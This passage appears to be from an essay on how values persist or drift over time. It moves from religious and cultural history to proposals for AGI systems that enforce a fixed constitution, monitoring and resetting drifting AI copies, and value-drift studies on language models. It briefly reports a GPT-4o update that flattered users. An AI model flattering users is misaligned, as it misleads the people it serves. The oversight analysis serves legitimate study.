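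Hardship alone, then, does not seem to hold a group together. *Costs do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) supports this with a comparison of 11 secular groups, including four American fraternities that demand a lot of their members. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offer a possible explanation. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a few bad years give them less reason to leave than they give members of a secular commune, who expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting it.

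The data cannot establish whether demanding rules make religious communes last longer. A commune with devoted members can ask more of them, and one that lasts has more time to add rules and leaves more records from which historians can count them. Several of the best-known religious communes were also founded by German immigrants who already shared a language and a congregation, which may have helped them stay together. Demanding rules can also make a group less likely to survive. The Shakers, one of the longest-lived groups, required celibacy, and they have shrunk from several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful.

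It is also unclear whether religion itself still affects whether communes survive. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, note that almost all earlier researchers found religious communes more likely to survive, but usually without controlling for other factors. They followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000 and controlled for location, leadership, shared meals and several other factors. Religion then had no significant direct effect. A commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land did predict survival.

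This is limited evidence against the idea that religion helps communes last. Five years is a short time, and if religion had helped the older communes survive, adjusting for age would hide some of its effect. The directory that Bader and colleagues used also omitted monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest and most durable communities. The nineteenth-century pattern may well be real, but it doesn't show that any founder could reproduce it.

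### Suppressing rivals

A church with an army behind it can use force on outsiders as well as members. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against heretics in southern France, whom later writers call Albigensians or Cathars. According to their enemies, they believed that an evil power had made the material world. After the crusaders took Béziers, the pope's representative reported that they had killed almost 20,000 people. Many of the dead must have been Catholics. The French crown and the Church won the war in 1229.

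But heretics still lived in the region, and finding them took nearly another century. In 1245 and 1246 two inquisitors questioned more than 5,000 people from the country around Toulouse and wrote down what they said about one another. The authorities burned Guillaume Bélibaste, the last known Cathar holy man in the region, in 1321. Historians disagree about how organised the heretics had been, and some think the inquisitors assembled a "Cathar church" out of scattered local customs. Either way, the beliefs the inquisitors were looking for disappeared, probably more because of patient record-keeping than because of the massacres.

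The Church had eliminated one rival in this part of France, but that had not made people there any less likely to accept another. By the 1560s, the cities of Nîmes and Montauban were Protestant strongholds.

### Attitudes that persist without a plan

If attitudes sometimes last for centuries with little help, a founder might need to do less than these examples suggest. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) examined whether German antisemitism was such an attitude. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348–50, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while people in other towns did not. Voigtländer and Voth compared these two groups of towns after the First World War. Their main results come from 325 places with direct evidence of medieval Jewish settlement and clear information about whether a plague-era pogrom took place.

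In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times more likely in towns with a history of plague pogroms. In 1928, when the Nazis won only 2.6% of the national vote, their share was 1.5 times higher in those towns. People there also sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and attacks on synagogues in 1938 were more common.

Jews had been largely absent from many of these towns for centuries in between, so the hostility must have survived without regular contact. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that it lasted partly because most of the towns were small and had few newcomers. Local customs may also have kept the hatred alive. Until 1968, the Bavarian town of Deggendorf held an annual festival to celebrate the killing of its Jews in the 1330s. The link was weaker in the northern trading cities of the Hanseatic League, in southern cities that were open to trade, and in cities that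 grew quickly after 1750. Geographical isolation made no direct difference. This suggests that a local tradition weakens when outsiders move in and do business, not merely when the town is easy to reach.

In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) ask why some societies hold on to traditions more than others. One of their examples is the Puritan colony on Providence Island, off Nicaragua, where settlers abandoned their traditional values in the early seventeenth century and took up large-scale slavery and privateering. They argue that tradition is useful when children live in much the same conditions as their parents did, but misleading when conditions change.

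They express this in a simple model. In each generation, people choose between two actions, and the right choice depends on which of two states the environment is in. The right action has a payoff of *β* and the wrong one has a payoff of −*β*. Some people learn which action is right, which reduces their payoff by *κ*, to *β* − *κ*. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation, with no such reduction. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability *Δ*, after which the two states are equally likely. If traditionalists make up a share *x* of the population, their expected payoff is *β*(1 − *x*)(1 − *Δ*)/(1 − *x*(1 − *Δ*)).

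This payoff falls as *x* rises, because traditionalists increasingly copy other traditionalists, who may be passing on an action that was right several shocks ago. The more successful type has more children, so the population settles where both types do equally well. Setting the two payoffs equal and writing *k* for *κ*/*β* gives *x* = (*k* − *Δ*)/(*k*(1 − *Δ*)). If learning uses up half the benefit of the right action, 89% of people are traditionalists when the chance of a shock per generation is 10%, 57% when it is 30%, and none when it is 50%.

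To test the idea, Giuliano and Nunn estimated how much average temperatures had varied across seventy 20-year generations between the years 500 and 1900, and matched these estimates to the places where people's ancestors had lived. People whose ancestors had experienced more variation said in surveys that tradition mattered less to them. In countries with more variation, older patterns of polygamy, cousin marriage and women's work had persisted less. Children of immigrants to the United States from those countries were less likely to marry someone of the same ancestry or to speak the family's language at home. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada were less likely to speak their traditional language if their ancestors' climate had varied more.

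If this is right, rulers could strengthen a tradition without teaching it, by keeping everything else the same. A society at technological maturity might also become more traditional by itself.

### Are these results real?

The main statistical objection is that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. Southern Italy differs from northern Italy in many ways, and almost any two of those differences will be correlated, whether or not one caused the other. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) demonstrates the problem with 250 imaginary towns. Each town has a "historical" value and an unrelated "modern" value, and nearby towns are similar on each. A standard test that ignored this similarity found a significant link in 38% of simulations, when it should have found one in about 5%. Kelly had already raised the problem in a 2019 paper with the same title.

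Conley and Kelly then re-analysed one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies, using a method that allows for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbouring places. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level. One came from a study of the Spanish Inquisition by Mauricio Drelichman, Jordi Vidal-Robert and Voth, who found that places with more inquisition trials are poorer and less trusting today, outcomes the inquisitors presumably did not intend.

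The German and climate results both came out at *p* = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In a less demanding check, Conley and Kelly added simple geographical trends to the original calculations. The German result stayed at *p* = 0.012, but the climate result rose from 0.011 to 0.28. They emphasise that they are not trying to disprove any individual study, and that a result which fails their test may still be true.

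The climate study has a further problem. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) compared the study's computer code with the published descriptions of its survey analysis of individuals and found major inconsistencies. A published correction dealt with some of them, but Bertoli and colleagues say that others remain and affect a substantial share of the observations. When they made the code match the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became "more nuanced". The tests on immigrants and Indigenous peoples are separate evidence and compare people living in the same place, so the idea may still be right. For now it seems plausible but not well established, and the evidence for the German finding is somewhat stronger.

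Even the German finding is about differences between towns, so attitudes could have changed enormously everywhere between 1349 and 1928 while the same towns remained the most hostile. The content of those attitudes did change. Medieval mobs accused Jews of poisoning wells and killing Christ, while the Nazis claimed that they were a dangerous race. The data also cannot distinguish hatred of Jews from hatred of minorities in general. This sort of persistence gives a founder little reason to expect that a particular doctrine would survive.

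### Religious liberty in 1864 and 1965

The Catholic Church has preserved its doctrines far more deliberately, so its reversals are more informative. In 1864 Pope Pius IX published the *Syllabus of Errors*, a list of 80 propositions that Catholics were to reject. These included the claims that everyone is free to adopt whatever religion reason leads them to consider true, and that it was no longer expedient for Catholicism to be the only religion of the state, to the exclusion of other forms of worship. In the accompanying encyclical, he repeated a predecessor's description of liberty of conscience and worship as "insanity".

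On 7 December 1965 the bishops at the Second Vatican Council voted by 2,308 to 70 for a declaration that every person has a right to religious freedom, in public as well as in private. They called on governments to recognise this right in law, within the limits of public order. Spain, where Franco's government had barred Protestants from worshipping publicly, changed its law in 1967 to follow the council.

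In 1864, a Catholic government that banned Protestant services could claim the pope's support. After 1965, the Church taught that such a ban normally violated a human right, even though the scriptures, the creeds and the papacy had survived the intervening century intact. Some Catholics refused to accept the new teaching, most prominently the French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who thought the Second Vatican Council had contradicted earlier popes.

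The standard Catholic reply comes from John Henry Newman, an English theologian who converted from Anglicanism in 1845 while finishing *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*. Newman argued that nobody can see everything a great idea implies when it first appears. Its implications emerge as believers argue about it and meet new circumstances, so doctrine can grow as a child grows into an adult, without becoming something else. His seven signs of genuine development include that the later doctrine keeps the same principles, follows logically from earlier teaching, appears in early hints, and protects that teaching instead of overturning it. In 2025, Pope Leo XIV named Newman a Doctor of the Church, one of its most honoured teachers.

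The council's bishops later made the same kind of argument as Newman. They said they were developing the teaching of recent popes and leaving unchanged the traditional duty of individuals and societies towards the true religion. They could also appeal to a very old principle that nobody can be forced to believe. Thomas Aquinas accepted it for people who had never been Christians, although he thought heretics could be compelled to keep their promises. The philosopher Thomas Pink offers another way to reconcile the documents. He argues that the council denied only the state's own authority to coerce people in religious matters, and that states had previously been coercing people on the Church's behalf, which the Church no longer asks them to do.

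One way to tell development from change is to apply the old and new principles to the same case. Suppose that a Protestant minister in Madrid in 1864 wants to hold a peaceful public service. If the principles of 1864 allow the government to stop him and those of 1965 do not, the Church has changed its answer, whatever the two documents have in common. The council based the right to religious freedom on human nature, so it is hard to argue that the minister lacked that right because times were different. Pink's reading avoids the contradiction, but it leaves open the possibility of the Church asking for such a ban again, which few bishops would now welcome.

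A second test is whether someone who claims that a doctrine unfolds from fixed principles can say in advance which later rulings would count as corruptions. Newman's signs are hard to use this way, because two thousand years of Christian writing contain early hints of many incompatible conclusions. In 1864, a theologian could have used Newman's signs to defend the state's duty to suppress false worship at least as easily as to defend religious liberty.

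Both tests suggest that the Church changed its teaching about what governments may do, even if it kept its belief that faith must be free. Whether this was value drift depends on whose approval counts. Pius IX would almost certainly have objected in 1864, though nobody knows what he would have thought after another century of experience. The Church also made the change through its own procedure for such questions, a council acting with the pope.

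Newman saw that his signs of genuine doctrinal development could not settle every dispute, and he concluded that believers needed an infallible authority to tell developments from corruptions. This may satisfy Catholics, but it lets the same office change a teaching and certify that it has not. A founder who wanted an independent check would have to leave difficult cases with their answers, as well as the principles, so that later readers could see when answers began to differ from the originals.

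## AI systems that keep and enforce a fixed constitution

Founders cannot settle every difficult case in advance. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that they could leave behind both a text and a mind that answers new questions. The mind might be an emulation of a founder's brain, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect newly designed AGI to arrive first, so they concentrate on an AI system that would discuss difficult cases with the founders at length. It would also keep a huge amount of data about the founders to predict what they would have thought about other cases.

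MacAskill's Forethought essay condenses the proposal into four steps. He assumes that one country, company or alliance already dominates the world militarily and wants to fix a constitution, which could be very complex. First, this dominant power aligns an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. Second, it gives the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country outright, or act as a court whose rulings bind every military and police robot. Third, the dominant power stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places. Fourth, as the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

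In this scheme, the stored mind is both the record of the constitution and its interpreter. Reloading it would produce the same judge every time, so the constitution would no longer depend on how new judges read it. No drafter of a constitution has been able to remove that dependence. In Honduras, newly appointed judges set aside the ban on re-election, and their predecessors could do nothing about it.

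Enforcement would depend on machines doing every job the order needs to survive, from soldiering to generating electricity. Nobody could then bring it down by going on strike or refusing to fire on a crowd. Opponents would have to attack it, and Finnveden and colleagues think loyal AI systems could watch for this at an affordable cost. They estimate that eight A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall a long way. They doubt that a dominant institution, with uncontested military and economic power, would need to watch everybody. It might be enough to control very destructive weapons, unauthorised departures into space and possibly the spread of certain ideas.

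MacAskill adds that two countries that distrusted each other could use a similar method to bind themselves to a treaty, provided each could verify what the other's military and police systems would obey.

This depends on aligning AI systems with the constitution, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that founders would face an easier version of the alignment problem than AI companies do. They would need only human-level systems, and they could use slow and expensive methods because no competitor could overtake them. They could also tolerate some error. For example, an AI system that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction would not have to handle every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stopped all the flagrant ones. However, founders could safely take their time only once their institution was dominant. If it used AI to become dominant,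 it may have had to build that AI in a hurry, and the same AI would then be helping to design the more carefully built system.

### Copies and majorities

The third step relies on error correction, a technique engineers already use. Suppose five machines each store a copy of the same item of the constitution, such as whether a president may serve a second term. In each period, each copy has a 1% chance of flipping from "no" to "yes", independently of the others. At the end of the period, the machines compare their copies and correct any that disagree with the majority.

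The record goes wrong only if at least three of the five copies flip in the same period. The chance of this is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵, or about 0.00000985. The three terms cover the ten possible sets of three copies, the five sets of four, and all five copies. A wrong majority would therefore occur about once in 100,000 periods, whereas a single copy would fail about once in 100.

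If nobody compared the copies and repaired the flipped ones, errors would build up, and after 69 periods the majority would be as likely to be wrong as right. With repairs, seven copies would fail about once in 3 million periods and eleven about once in 2 billion. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Engineers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work then grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*.

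These figures depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose a faulty software update corrupts all five copies at once, on average once in 10,000 periods. The record then fails about once in 9,100 periods, and adding copies cannot make failures rarer than once in 10,000 periods.

Some shared causes are physical, such as a meteor that destroys a whole data centre. Finnveden and colleagues would store copies across the Earth, and eventually on other planets, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. They think natural disasters on that scale are rare. Even if an asteroid or a volcano blocked the sun with dust for years, machines could keep running on nuclear power.

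Keeping copies far apart does not protect against a flaw that every copy already contains. If the AGI misunderstood the constitution when its makers approved it, error correction would preserve the misunderstanding, just as careful scribes preserved whichever edition of Jeremiah they were copying.

Group decisions raise the same difficulty. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then following the majority. This would cancel out drift that is effectively random, but not a mistake that all the systems tend to make. The systems may also stop being independent if they can see one another's choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied populations of identical language models whose members were influenced by the group's accumulated recommendations, and concluded that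 such populations are prone to herding. An institution could make its judges vote before they confer, but five copies of one model would still be much less independent than five machines with separate hardware faults, so the calculations above would overstate how safe the copies were.

### Telling drift from learning

Error correction ensures that computers store data and run programs correctly, but a program that learns can run exactly as written and still end up with different goals. An AI system governing a changing world must keep learning facts and adjusting its rules of thumb. If its goals were stored in a separate file, protecting that file would be enough. But in humans, the only general intelligence studied so far, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AGI is similar, new experience could occasionally shift its values.

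Goals that depend on concepts pose a further problem, because the concepts can change. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote per person, and people later become able to copy themselves as software. Somebody who makes a thousand copies might be entitled to one vote or to a thousand. The constitution's wording fits either answer, so it would be unclear whether a governing AI system that picked one had drifted from the constitution or applied it properly to new facts.

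The founders' solution is to restart the original judge, which has learned nothing since they approved it. But someone has to explain to it what simulated people are before it can rule on their votes, and the ruling may depend on the explanation.

*AGI and Lock-in* lists three signs that new information has caused drift. The most obvious is a conclusion that contradicts something the original expressed so clearly that any sensible listener would notice. Another is that a less-informed copy hears a short but fair summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning or wishes and is confident that the better-informed copy has broken a rule the less-informed one never wanted broken. Drift may also have occurred if the judgment depends on something the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

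The last two signs suggest ways of checking. For important decisions, the institution could reload many copies of the judge and brief each one differently, varying the order of the evidence and arguments. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and all of them could compare conclusions afterwards. The institution could also have less-informed copies question better-informed ones about their reasoning and object if they hear something the original would have rejected.

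Briefing several judges differently is a good test of whether a ruling is arbitrary. If they all decide that a person and her thousand copies share one vote, the order of the arguments probably did not determine the ruling. But the same new fact might still have moved them all toward a ruling that the founders would have hated. If the judges split evenly, the constitution may not contain an answer.

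The other check is harder to interpret. If a copy that has only just heard of simulated people rejects the idea of software voting, the founders might really have been appalled by it, or the copy might not yet have learned enough to judge. The Catholic Church's change of mind on religious liberty shows the difficulty. If the Church had stored a copy of Pius IX in 1864, it could have asked both a freshly loaded Pius and one that had lived through the century in between about the declaration of 1965. It would then have known what each of them thought, which no historian can find out, but it would still have had to decide which one to obey.

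So the founders would have to decide in advance how much learning to accept. Finnveden and colleagues write that the line between drift and an appropriate reaction to new information will depend on the goal. Founders who distrust all change can give the least-informed copy a veto, but this will block more legitimate learning the more the world changes. Founders who trust reflection can instead defer to the best-informed copy, which gives them less protection against drift.

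Reloaded judges could not do the everyday work of government, because that work takes experience. Under the proposal, systems that have changed little would therefore supervise those that have learned a lot, test them regularly, and return them to an earlier state if necessary. The proposal includes the caveat that frequent resets could be a serious wrong if the AI systems have moral standing. A central interpreter would settle what the constitution means. The other systems would only have to intend to follow its rulings and ask when they were unsure, which is easier to check than whether each of them has absorbed a complicated set of values. Having a central interpreter would also stop systems in different places from gradually developing different values and then fighting over them. But a single interpreter is a single point of failure, so the institution might appoint several and have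 them resolve their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

Supervisors must also be able to follow what the supervised systems are doing. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines a training method that rewards a language model for answers that can be checked automatically. On tasks that were new to the models, this method changed their language more than training on example answers did. Models of the same type whose training runs differed only in their random starting point became less legible to each other. The paper also proves that, in its mathematical model, limiting this change limits the reward a language model can expect to earn. The findings concern language, not values, and a dominant institution could accept less capable systems to keep them readable. But if the findings hold for later systems, an original judge might struggle to understand successors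 that had spent centuries learning to solve new problems.

### Refusing to inquire

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a sufficiently cautious institution could decline to pursue a question if the judges kept disagreeing, or if the supervisors kept concluding that anybody who had considered a certain argument had been corrupted by it. The institution could choose an option that was not ideal but was certain not to be disastrous, and use simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. In the voting example, it might just ban people from copying themselves.

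A more fearful institution could avoid all unnecessary philosophy and, if it had the power, stop everyone else from doing it. Its values could then last even if they were incoherent, as long as nobody investigated them. In the extreme case, it could also halt technological and social change, so that its judges never faced a situation the founders had not considered.

Halting technological and philosophical progress would do great harm. A society that stopped developing technology could not cure the diseases it still had. If it stopped before it could settle other planets, it would also die with the Earth's plants and animals, probably in one or two billion years. Halting philosophy would preserve the founders' moral mistakes. For example, if the Americans of 1787 had been able to halt it, their descendants might still be keeping slaves.

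A government whose machine soldiers can't be persuaded to rebel has little reason to repress what its subjects say. But if an argument could change the machines' values, that kind of repression might return, because the government would have to stop people from inventing or spreading the argument. A filter can recognise arguments that have already caused trouble, but to recognise a new one, a system has to understand it well enough to see where it leads, and that system might then be persuaded.

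Some founders could not protect their values by refusing inquiry. If they wanted to fix only the rule that laws must survive public argument, banning an argument would break that rule. Refusing inquiry suits founders who already know what conclusions they want, so the easiest values to stabilise may be those that leave the least room for correction.

Finnveden and colleagues also qualify their claim by noting that, if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, institutions with very different starting points might converge on similar behaviour after enough philosophy. In that case, a wide variety of values could still last for millions of years, but only in institutions that refused to look into certain questions.

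### Do trained values stay fixed?

There is no AGI to test, so the evidence comes from today's language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to produce the kind of answer raters prefer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) investigated which stage determines the views a model expresses. They saved versions of four small open models during training and asked these versions 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

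Fine-tuning set the models' views very early. In one case, fine-tuning a model on logs of real chatbot conversations raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on a different set of examples made its answers more supportive of immigration instead. Preference optimisation with a standard dataset usually changed the answers much less, although one version raised support on climate change by 27 points.

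The early values lasted mainly because the data used in the second stage, preference optimisation, gave little signal to change them. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly identical values. When they built a dataset with a clear contrast in values, preference optimisation could reshape the models' views. A founder therefore can't count on values, once set, to resist later training.

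Even training that has nothing to do with values can change a model's values. *VISA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on factual knowledge sharply shifted its scores on four scales of values. This is a small version of the drift that worried Finnveden and his co-authors. *VISA* also describes the opposite problem, in which training a model to hold particular values makes it forget some of what it knew.

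Identical copies can also diverge. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one model and 90% from Republicans for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the type of model. In one type, the copies diverged substantially even on subjects left out of this training. If an institution's copies learned from the people around them, they might come to enforce different constitutions in different places.

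All these experiments measured answers to questions, mostly in small models, and a model's stated opinion on immigration is not a goal that it pursues. The experiments also changed the models' weights, whereas today's models can take in new facts as text without any such change. An institution could brief its reloaded judges in the same way, so the results are less worrying for the judges than for the working systems, which MacAskill expects to update their weights as they learn.

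Developers can also fail to get the behaviour they want from the start. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's formal tests had not caught the problem, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A leading AI company thus failed to prevent flattery, which seems much easier than keeping a model faithful to a constitution for centuries.

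*AGI and Lock-in* estimates a better-than-even chance that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. Later evidence doesn't refute this, because the estimate assumes much better tools and an institution willing to spend heavily on them. But the evidence does suggest that founders would have to engineer stable values and should not expect them by default.

### Entrenchment that nobody intends

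AI might also slow moral change without anyone planning it. Language models learn from what people currently write and prefer, and then talk to hundreds of millions of people. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues argued that this could entrench moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. They proposed training AI to follow, or even anticipate, moral progress. To make this testable, they fine-tuned 18 language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, two for each century, as stand-ins for people of the time. An algorithm could then learn from earlier centuries and try to predict the values of later ones.

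The test gives higher scores for resembling later centuries, so it treats any later change as progress. That assumption works when the later century abolished slavery, but the test would also reward an algorithm for predicting a moral decline. The historical models are imperfect stand-ins for their periods, because they all started as Llama 3 models, which had already been trained on modern text.

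*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tries to show how entrenchment could happen. It uses "lock-in" more narrowly than Finnveden and his co-authors do, to mean that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate some quantity. The people make their own observations and also consult the AI, which bases its answer partly on what they believe. Nobody allows for this, so people mistake their own opinions, repeated back by the AI, for new evidence.

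The outcome depends on how strong the echo is. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of *λ*₂. Each time an opinion goes out to everyone and comes back, its weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this number is below 1, the echo fades and the group eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence comes in, and the group becomes ever more confident of something false. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to pass this threshold. With millions of users it looks very easy to pass, but according to the paper, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

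The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that could see everyone's beliefs. On all four political and social topics they tried, the group ended up close to one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same model played every person and the authority, and the researchers told each simulated person how far to trust the authority.

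Qiu and colleagues' data on real users are more interesting, but mixed. They analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. All three times a new version of a model replaced an old one, the trend in the main measure turned downwards. An analysis of the most active users also pointed towards less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to feedback from users.

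*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that many people who consult similar AI systems may make similar decisions, even if their preferences differ. According to the paper, no one has yet studied the full loop, in which people's more uniform output becomes training data for the next systems.

Personal assistants might have a similar effect on each user separately. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model a person with values *V*, an assistant with an estimate *M* of those values, and a set of values *E* that would suit current conditions best. The person learns from experience at a rate *w*, and the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate with strength *α*, while updating that estimate at a rate *λ*:

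d*V*/d*t* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

If *E* moves at a steady speed, the person ends up (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) steps behind it. With the paper's default values, *α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updates its picture of the user ten times more slowly, the delay rises to 220 steps. An assistant that keeps up with its user therefore does much less harm than one that relies on an old profile.

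Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a risk of value lock-in, but in this calculation people's values still change as fast as conditions do, with a delay. In the paper's simulation of a sudden change in conditions, people with strongly influential assistants (*α* = 0.5) appear to get stuck. But the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, and with the default values for the other settings, the equations imply that the gap would halve about every 90 steps. The simulation therefore seems to show a slow recovery, which could still be very harmful if conditions changed often. In the model, some values are best for each set of conditions, so resisting change always counts as a mistake. A founder who wanted to preserve present values might see the delay as an advantage.

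Developers may be able to weaken these loops. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), researchers trained models to be less sensitive to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a simulated loop, feedback-driven drift and two related errors fell by 65% to 91% on average. The simulation used simple formulas in place of people, so nobody knows how well this would work with real users.

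AI systems could also push people apart. In the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues drew on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each model learned mainly from its own users, the models could diverge further and attract even more distinct audiences. In a small test, pooling feedback from both parties reduced the share of questions on which paired models disagreed from 32% to 4%. But a company that pooled all its users' feedback would also bring its models closer to the single shared adviser in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

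## Simulated communities that are reset when beliefs or rulers change

An AI system that enforced a constitution would govern people whose views could still change, but Karnofsky's reset would act on the people as well. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes how this might happen. A community of simulated people forms its own government, either by overpowering the government it lived under or with that government's consent. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals protections for basic human rights. Its head wants to keep himself or a favourite ideology in power for ever. He gains access to the source code of the virtual environment, or sends robots to alter the server, and rewrites the environment so that certain things, such as who rules, can never change. Whenever one of those things is about to change, the software either blocks the action that would change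 it or returns the community to an earlier state.

Someone outside could still hack or destroy the server, though Karnofsky imagines that by then it might be light-years from anyone who would want to. Simulated people need not age, and their surroundings need not wear out or run short of anything, so several of the usual causes of change would be weak even before the first reset.

Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing, but he thinks it could be a force for good "if used wisely enough", by keeping dictators out of power or protecting certain human rights. A civilisation that was fair, prosperous and committed to freedom could use it to stay that way for a very long time. In his later post on the weak points of the argument, he admits that his treatment of the idea is hand-wavy and that he is far from confident in it.

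### Archives, judges and populations

Founders could store simulated people without running them. A stored person learns nothing, so their values cannot drift, and copies and error correction could protect the file as well as they protect a constitution. If the Shakers had left such files, somebody could restart the community after the last member died. But an archive has no effect on the world until somebody runs it, and that person also chooses when to wake the believers, how many to wake and what surroundings to give them.

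Founders could also wake stored people for a few hours to rule on a hard case, like the reloaded judges of an AI-enforced constitution. Their beliefs would have little time to change before the controller returned them to storage.

Karnofsky's reset applies to a population that lives under the fixed order for years. Its members work, quarrel, make friends and read, any of which may change their beliefs. Such a population is much harder to keep stable than a file, but it is closer to what religious founders usually want, which is for people to live by the creed and not merely remember it.

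### What the controller watches and does

The controller's software has to monitor the community, compare what it finds with a limit, and respond. It can easily check who holds an office, because the environment's records would show it. To check which religion is dominant, it needs a definition and a threshold. If at least 90% of residents must belong to the founders' church, somebody has to decide whether to count people who attend but doubt, or members of a reform movement that claims to be the true version of that church.

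A controller could watch people far more closely than any government has. Karnofsky notes that whoever controls the server could monitor everything about the people on it, and that powerful figures could make many copies of themselves to do the watching. But a controller with a complete record of someone's simulated neurons would still have to work out what that person believed. It might be simpler to copy the person, have a trusted friend ask the copy, and delete the copy afterwards. Karnofsky suggests that people could use temporary copies to test themselves for bias, presenting the same argument to each copy in a different way. A controller could use the same technique for interrogation.

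A tight limit triggers a reset earlier than a loose one, when there is less to throw away, but it also triggers resets over fads that would have passed. Residents who know the limit can exploit it. For example, a politician who had just lost an election could trigger a reset by persuading enough supporters to leave the church for a week. This would give him another chance at the election, but it would also erase his memory of what he had done.

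The mildest response is to block an act. Karnofsky notes that software could make physical coercion impossible by never transmitting the signals for a punch or a gunshot. People would keep their memories and opinions, including their views on being blocked. Much of the human rights protection he hopes for could work this way, without resets. Blocking is less suitable for stopping a dictator who wins a fair vote, because the controller would have to overrule voters who would still want him afterwards.

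The controller could instead restore only the belief or ruler that had changed. Reinstating a ruler might only require changing a record, but restoring a belief would require editing people's minds, and beliefs seem to be closely connected to memories and habits. Someone whose faith had been restored might still remember the argument that ended it, and lose their faith again.

Restoring the whole community is the crudest response to an unwanted change, but it requires only a good backup, not an understanding of how minds work. A controller might therefore be able to do it long before it could safely edit a belief. Restoring the backup would also erase every friendship and discovery since it was made, which may or may not harm anyone.

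A full reset also works best on a community with no outside contacts. If residents traded with outsiders, the reset would erase their memory of their contracts, but the outsiders would still remember them. News from outside would also differ the second time, unless the controller replayed the old messages.

### How many histories a stable one would use up

To illustrate resets with invented numbers, suppose a community of 10,000 people has a 20% chance of staying within its founders' limits over a century. The controller checks the community at the end of the century and, if it has gone outside the limits, restores it to its starting state and runs the century again.

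On average, it takes 1/0.2 = 5 runs to get one acceptable century, so the controller discards four. A century for 10,000 people is a million person-years, so it discards up to 4 million person-years for every century it keeps. The figure would be lower if the controller noticed departures early and stopped those runs. About one century in nine would need more than ten runs. If the simulated people ran a thousand times faster than biological ones, which Karnofsky thinks may be possible, five runs would take six months of outside time.

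Without resets, this community's chance of staying within the limits for ten centuries in a row is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If the controller resets the community after each failure and saves a new backup after each acceptable century, it would need to simulate about 50 centuries on average to get ten acceptable ones in a row. If it always returned to the founding backup instead, it would need about 12 million.

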